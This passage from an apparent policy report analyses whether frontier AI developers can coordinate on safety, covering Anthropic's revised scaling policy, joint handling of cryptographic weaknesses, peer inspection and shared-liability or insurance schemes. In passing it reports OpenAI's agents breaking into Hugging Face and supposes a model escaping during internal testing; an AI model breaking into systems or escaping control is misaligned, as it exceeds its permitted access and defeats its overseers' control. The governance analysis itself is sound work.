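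Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. The company also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. These problems would have troubled a careful developer even if it had no rivals.

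Some promises in the new policy depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and has an AI system that could replace its whole research staff or bring a similarly dramatic acceleration. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a system can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

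Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation people worry about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Armstrong and colleagues predicted that a leading team that can see its rivals' progress would take care in proportion to its lead, and the policy looks much like that.

Many people felt that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company "to a mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some critics now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Whether or not the criticism is fair, the change probably lowered p, the trust that rivals place in each other's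 promises. But a promise to be careful if others are careful is easier to believe, because the company has less reason to break it.

This is strong evidence that competition can defeat one company's voluntary promise, but much weaker evidence that developers would break rules that applied to all of them. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

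Reports about OpenAI suggest the same thing, but with less detail. Thomas doesn't say how much OpenAI cut its testing time or which tests it shortened. A company might test faster because it has better tools or because it has stopped looking for some dangers, and only in the second case would the race have outweighed caution. OpenAI had also promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival qualified.

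### Can competition make companies more careful?

Amodei thinks rivals can also push each other towards safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023.

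The frameworks are real, and competition for researchers is a plausible reason for a company to care about its reputation. But publishing a framework doesn't slow a company down, and Anthropic dropped the part of its own framework that might have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there encourages the others to go faster too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz also disputes how much Anthropic has sacrificed, writing that it sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

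In September 2026, OpenAI also held back part of a new model, Astra. It planned a broad release but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models weren't too dangerous. A partial delay costs much less than holding back a whole model because most of the product stays on sale.

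### Cooperation over broken codes

The best recent example of cooperation concerns cryptography. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. Both are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

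So two fierce rivals can agree on how to handle dangerous knowledge. They even gave up a little of their race for prestige by not publishing the exact dates of their discoveries, which makes it hard for either to claim to have been first.

But the agreement didn't set either company back in the race for customers or for more capable AI. Neither agreed to delay a model, and keeping an attack secret doesn't help a competitor. Publishing it would have antagonized the government and could have exposed the company's own systems, which both companies are moving to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027. In the terms Askell and colleagues use, C was low and B was not much worse than A, so even companies that barely trusted each other could cooperate. The government was also involved throughout. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings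 had rattled markets, which gave the government and both companies a reason to calm people down together.

In earlier cases, companies gave up just as little. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other organisations signed a letter warning that only months remained to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter called for "collective action", but the action it describes is mostly better defence of critical infrastructure.

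A harder test would come if one developer had a model ready to sell, the industry body told it to wait, and a rival released a similar model in the meantime. Amodei came closer to asking for that kind of restraint in his September plan, which proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. He also treated another company's accident as a warning to all, urging every developer to behave as if it had been responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the agreement between the two companies a rare moment, but notes that other forces were still pushing for speed.

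Anthropic immediately adopted one part of the plan on its own, committing to let independent evaluators work inside the company. That is a serious commitment, but it doesn't require the company to slow down. The agreed limits on speed needed the other developers' cooperation and, in some cases, the government's help with legal obstacles. About two weeks later, the developers' leaders went to the White House to sign the voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

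### What rivals won't show each other

Developers can't keep a promise to match their rivals' precautions if they don't know what those precautions are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditional promises apply. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said in a later report that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Someone would therefore have to inspect each company and report the findings to the others.

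In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for problems that their own tests might have missed, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic's finding in favor of o3 is a good sign that rivals can judge each other honestly. But testing models already on the market reveals far less to a competitor than inspecting how a company trains its next one.

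Competitors could learn the most from a developer's training methods, which inspectors increasingly need to see. Amodei wants evaluators to assess these methods as well as finished models. Yet even Anthropic's own regular staff don't all get its complete risk reports. The company now guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with a few details removed, partly because some of the information is highly sensitive. It is hard to imagine Anthropic showing that material to engineers on loan from Google, as an American utility would show its records to engineers from another utility.

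Independent evaluators could get around this. Amodei suggests groups such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could confirm publicly that a company had kept its promise without revealing how its models work. But an industry that relied on them would lose some of what made INPO effective. Evaluators may know less than a rival's engineers about the newest methods, and a chief executive may find their criticism less embarrassing than a bad grade read in front of his competitors.

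Secrecy may also lead a developer to overestimate its rivals and rush unnecessarily, or to suspect cheating where there is none. Armstrong and colleagues show that ignorance about capabilities can make teams more careful, but their model assumes that each team correctly predicts how the others will behave, which suspicious companies may fail to do.

### Competitors outside the rules

Even if every member obeyed, the rule could fail because of an outsider, a competitor it doesn't bind. In the last row of the five-firm table, an outsider takes a point of the prize from each member. Each member loses $4.8bn as a result, so they would reject the rule. They would be better off without it if the outsider took more than 0.04 of a point (worth $0.2bn) from each of them.

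How much business an outsider could take depends on how far behind it is. If the members are six months ahead and the rule delays them by one month, they still have a better product, and most customers have little reason to leave. The same delay could put the outsider in front if it is only weeks behind. The larger the members' lead, the more cautious they could be without losing it, much like the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

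Chinese developers are the outsiders that American companies mention most. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks a coordinated slowdown could leave the American lead intact, and he wants to combine strict export controls with talks with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. They may be right about a short delay, but each further month shortens the lead, and if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

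The joint statement on cryptography shows how companies can cite outsiders' research as a reason to continue their own. "American labs are not the only research labs," OpenAI and Anthropic wrote, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good reason to find weaknesses early so that people can fix them, but a worse reason to forgo another month of testing before selling a model, since that testing may reveal the weaknesses.

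Chinese companies might also distrust a body that their American competitors founded. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents Anthropic's safety work as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. Gomez, in Canada, made much the same complaint about the Standards Authority. The American and Chinese governments have made some progress, and in November Amodei welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't stop a company from taking a slower rival's customers.

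Openly released models pose a different problem. An industry body could persuade a company not to release its next model openly, but it couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A model well behind the leaders may not threaten the $500bn prize, but it could still attract customers who mainly want a low price. It could also cause an accident that turned the public against all AI, and the industry body's members would suffer for the carelessness of someone they had no power to inspect.

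Members of a safety regime also have to spend more on defending themselves as more developers stay out of it. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of the most advanced systems protect those systems against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats in this way.

The companies willing to join could still form a body. If a precaution costs money but causes no delay, an outsider gains little from it, and the members in the example keep most of their $0.2bn. Reporting incidents, guarding models against theft and letting evaluators watch training would probably qualify. Holding back a finished model for several months wouldn't, unless the members were well ahead or the outsider had to wait as well.

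## Can law create a shared fate?

A careful developer has little reason to pay for inspecting a careless one if, after an accident, customers would move to a rival and the government would protect the rest of the industry. A legislature could change that by making every developer pay part of the damage. American reactor owners have been subject to such a law since 1975, and three proposals would tie AI developers together in comparable ways.

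### The bill for somebody else's reactor

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles who pays when a reactor accident harms the public. At first, private insurers covered $60 million and the federal government promised another $500 million. At the end of 1975 Congress added a layer between the two, requiring every owner of a large reactor to contribute after a major accident at anyone's plant. This layer grew with each reactor that opened. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress, that by November 1982 owners would have owed up to $5 million for each of 80 reactors after such an accident, and the government's promise to large reactors was no longer needed.

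The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | The most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500m per site |
| Shared premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158m per reactor, $15bn in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, about $7.9m per reactor |
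| Anything beyond | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) limits owners' yearly payments to $24.7 million per reactor, so paying a full bill would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the surcharge, at about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing above that. Thomas writes that the government provides the tier above the first $500 million, but that money would come from the reactor owners.

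An owner's share of the premiums depends only on how many reactors it has. An owner with a spotless record pays as much per reactor as one that has narrowly avoided several accidents, and sharing the premiums gives neither any right to inspect the other.

### Why it did not prevent Three Mile Island

The law was just over three years old when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted, and the accident never triggered the shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which was less than the first layer's limit of $140 million according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The clean-up cost about $973 million, but Price-Anderson covers harm to the public, not damage to the owner's plant.

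Even an owner who had thought hard about the shared premiums would have had little reason to inspect anyone. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year, apparently for all American reactors together. If every such accident used up the whole shared layer, an owner today would expect to pay about $0.8m a year for each reactor (0.005 × $158m). INPO cost its members slightly more than that in 2010. At the original rate of $5m, the expected payment would have been $25,000 a year. Reactors were probably more dangerous in the 1970s, but even at ten times the risk, the expected payment would have been only $250,000 a year.

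So the shared premiums were too small to pay for an inspectorate, and they gave owners no means of disciplining each other. The utilities acted when they feared losing their reactors, and the link between INPO and their mutual insurer later added a financial penalty for bad conduct. Three Mile Island shows that a small shared bill doesn't produce peer inspection, but it leaves open what a large one would do.

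### A $60 billion bill for four rivals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme under which AI developers would face a far larger bill. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay claims owed by a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

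Suppose firm A, one of five, causes $100bn of damage and can pay $40bn before it runs out of money. Firms B to E must pay the other $60bn. The table assumes that A has a 1% chance of causing such an accident each year, and that good inspections would halve that chance.

| Firm | Share of assessed risk | Payment after the accident | Expected cost per year | Yearly saving from inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
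| B | 40% | $24bn | $240m | $120m |
| C | 30% | $18bn | $180m | $90m |
| D | 20% | $12bn | $120m | $60m |
| E | 10% | $6bn | $60m | $30m |
| All four | 100% | $60bn | $600m | $300m |

Without the law, the victims would be left $60bn short, and inspections would save the four firms nothing in damages. With the law, B, C or D would gain from a $50m inspection programme at A even if it paid the full cost, though each would prefer another firm to pay. E would take part only if the others shared the cost.

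Riskier firms have more reason to inspect A, so the safest firm has the least, even though it may be the best judge of what A is doing wrong. Friedman wants the formula to reward caution, but the measures he suggests mostly capture size. A developer that doubled its safety staff would owe no less unless the formula also counted precautions, which someone would then have to check.

Friedman gives B to E no formal power over A. He expects them to negotiate safety agreements with outside audits and shared safety tools, and he would write an antitrust exemption into the law to make clear that this is allowed. A might refuse to sign. Halving its own risk saves A only 0.005 × $40bn = $200m a year, so it would turn down a precaution that cost $300m. But the others could pay A $150m to take it, and all five would be better off.

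That bargain fails if the precaution also makes A lose its place in the race. In the earlier five-firm race, a firm gained $5.2bn by cheating, while the four rivals here save only $300m a year between them, so they could never afford to pay A to hold back. The scheme still has one advantage over a voluntary association, because nobody can resign from it. A developer that left a safety agreement would still owe its share of the damages for everyone else's accidents.

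### An insurer that can refuse

Trout's compulsory mutual would put less of the developers' money at stake but give them much more power over each other. Only the few frontier companies would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each company would need cover of about $2 billion or more. They would pay annual premiums and, as owners of the mutual, share its surpluses and losses.

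Trout would bar "pure captives", insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Google or Microsoft could otherwise insure itself and have no stake in anyone else's conduct. He doesn't expect ordinary insurers to provide enough cover. The insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of that amount, and he thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. If developers wouldn't form a mutual, he would have the government threaten to make insurers cover them jointly, at higher premiums.

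If A's accident used up a $2bn policy and the other four refilled the fund equally, each would pay $500m. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, halving it would save the four only $10m a year in total, too little to pay for the $50m inspections. The saving would be larger in practice, because accidents that cause $2bn of damage should be more common than ones that cause $100bn. But the limit would probably still have to be well above $2bn before rivals had enough financial reason alone to be vigilant.

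But the mutual wouldn't have to persuade A. The Institute for Law & AI lists the tools insurers already use on careless clients, including safety conditions, audits, higher premiums and refusing to pay a client that broke the terms. When the law requires insurance, an insurer can also keep a company out of business by declining to cover it, which is a stronger threat than any voluntary association has. A's competitors would own the mutual, however, so its board would have the same conflicts of interest as a five-member inspectorate voting to suspend one of its members. A pool of outside insurers would avoid this but would know less about AI.

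The two schemes could work together. Friedman would have shared liability begin where insurance ends, and he expects developers to respond by forming mutuals. Many of the largest American law firms have done this despite competing for the same clients. Members would then have a reason to use the insurer's powers, because they would share the large bill for losses above their insurance.

### Losing legal protection together

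*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and accept a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue it for harm that came from a customer misusing its model. No developer would pay another's debts under this plan.

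If a body neglected its work, for instance by ignoring a member's violations, the commission could revoke its licence and every member would lose the protection. Ball imagines two developers that both choose the most lenient body. One of them causes a major harm, the commission revokes the body's licence, and the other developer is exposed to lawsuits too. Knowing this could happen, both should have chosen a stricter body. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

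An innocent member's loss would depend on the lawsuits it then faced. The loss could be enormous for a company whose model had just helped a criminal, but trivial for one that could join another body the next month. Some versions of the plan would also remove the protection for large harms, perhaps those above $500 million in property damage, so losing the licence would not increase developers' liability for the worst disasters. The protection never covers a developer's own use of its models, so a model escaping during internal testing would give no member a reason to worry about its body's licence.

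Members have little direct power over a careless peer. They can press their body to be stricter or leave for another one, but only the body can withdraw a single developer's protection. Splitting developers among several bodies also leaves each developer with fewer peers to watch it. If five developers spread over three bodies, at least one would be alone in its body. Ball wants some bodies to serve particular niches, which makes this more likely.

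### When the whole industry is too poor

A company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes. Firm A loses $40bn whether its accident costs $100bn or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. Friedman replies that his scheme greatly increases the money available. In the example, the total rises from $40bn to $100bn, but only if firms B to E can pay. A start-up may not have $6bn, and after the disaster its investors would probably be unwilling to provide it.

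Price-Anderson reduces this danger by spreading payments over several years, but Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller owners, and those with several reactors, might struggle if the yearly charge rose above $50 million. Their report estimates the damage from the worst American reactor accidents at $6 billion to $57 billion, so a severe one could exhaust the nuclear pool. The damage from an AI disaster could be far larger. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no group of AI companies could pay.

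AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests collecting money for damages in advance through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the full sum as collateral, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Regulators could require such bonds as a condition of a licence. The bonds would cover damages up to their value, but the losses would fall on investors rather than rival developers, so developers would have no new reason to inspect each other.

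### Money that comes after the harm

Thomas objects that some harms are irreversible, so a system that acts after the event is too late to prevent them. Courts are also slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

Friedman and Trout would answer that the prospect of paying changes what companies do beforehand. Their argument is most convincing for insurance, since a developer pays its premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. But a premium rewards caution only if the insurer can tell which developers are cautious. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two sceptics whom Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could do this for AI, given insurers' difficulties with cyberattacks. Trout accepts that it would be hard, but replies that even a crude premium, based on the scale of a company's operations, would discourage the company from releasing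 models too fast and too widely, and that an insurer can demand particular safeguards without being able to price them exactly.

That seems right for dangers people have already identified, but Trout's own review of past catastrophes shows that insurers can miss new ones. They have priced nuclear risks fairly well, but they didn't foresee the terrorist attacks of 2001 or the business closures during the pandemic. Trout points out that governments didn't foresee those either. He would therefore require the insurer to search systematically for new threats.

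Ball's yearly audits also take place before any harm but, as with insurance, they prevent an accident only if somebody acts on the findings. A developer that expects to win the race before it has to pay for any harm may not care how much it would owe.

### Relying on the others to pay

Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Friedman's main safeguard against it is that the other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has exhausted its own money. A then loses $40bn with or without the scheme, so the scheme gives it no reason to become more careless. Its only new reason to become more careful is whatever pressure its rivals can apply.

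Friedman admits that bankrupting A could be a mistake. A might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. But rescuing A earlier would weaken its incentive to reduce risk. If the others began paying once A had paid $20bn, halving its risk would save A only $100m a year instead of $200m. Friedman suggests treating the others' money as a loan that A must repay, and cutting A off from government grants.

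He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because today the public bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. Moving that cost to A's rivals at least puts it on companies that can do something about it, and the more reckless A becomes, the more reason they have to watch A. In the example, the earlier rescue would raise what the rivals save each year through inspections from $300m to $400m. This is a good argument for preferring shared liability to the present situation, but it again assumes that the rivals can make A change.

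Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds that charge everyone a flat rate, such as the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Price-Anderson's shared premiums have the same weakness. Trout thinks mutuals do best, and nearly all the well-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve them.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Shared liability gives B to E a reason to catch A's mistakes early, but also a reason to protect A after an accident. They owe $60bn if a court holds A liable and nothing if it doesn't, so they would want A to win and might be tempted to hide what their own inspectors had found. Reactor owners had a similar motive when they pressed the two sides in the Three Mile Island lawsuit to settle. The members of one of Ball's private bodies would have it too if they discovered a violation that their body had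 missed, since they could all lose their protection if they reported it.

Ball's design is a partial answer. The commission would revoke a body's licence for negligence, not merely because a member had an accident, so a body that promptly punished a violation would have a good defence. A developer that behaved deceitfully would lose its protection in any case.

A company can reduce its liability without making anyone safer by destroying records, and Trout calls insurers' preference for legal manoeuvres over real precautions the "most severe failure mode" of regulation by insurance. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. It would then gain nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness, though it could still gain by hiding evidence that its model was involved. If companies had to pay only when they fell below normal industry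 practice, an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer to keep that practice undemanding, and strict liability would help with this danger too.

A law on shared liability could also reduce a developer's share if that developer had warned the government about the problem before the accident. The $60bn bill would then give developers a reason to speak up, as long as the government acted on their warnings.

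### The government behind the bill

Each scheme needs the government to make it work. Friedman concedes that shared liability "loses its bite" if courts rarely hold developers responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, similarly think insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their own costs without liability behind it. Nuclear law avoids much of this uncertainty by directing claims to the reactor's operator and, after the most serious accidents, not requiring victims to prove that anyone was at fault. Trout's mutual depends on a legal requirement to insure, and Ball's plan depends on a commission willing to strip several leading developers of their protection at once.

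Congress would also have to insist on payment. After a $100bn disaster, it might decide that charging four surviving developers $60bn would let China take the lead in AI, and cancel the debt. If developers saw a 50% chance of that, B to E would expect inspecting A to save them $150m a year instead of $300m. Price-Anderson doesn't show whether Congress would insist, because claims from the worst American reactor accident never reached the shared layer. It would also be hard to collect under American law from a foreign developer with no assets in the country, or from someone who had modified a downloaded model.

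A shared fate created by law therefore depends on a government backstop and can't replace one. Trout worries that private oversight could even hinder the growth of public expertise, though he notes that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with the airbag. If Congress had to choose between shared liability and the power to stop a dangerous release, the power to stop a release would be worth more, since it works before the harm and doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay. Adding shared liability would give developers a reason to tell the regulator which rivals to look at.
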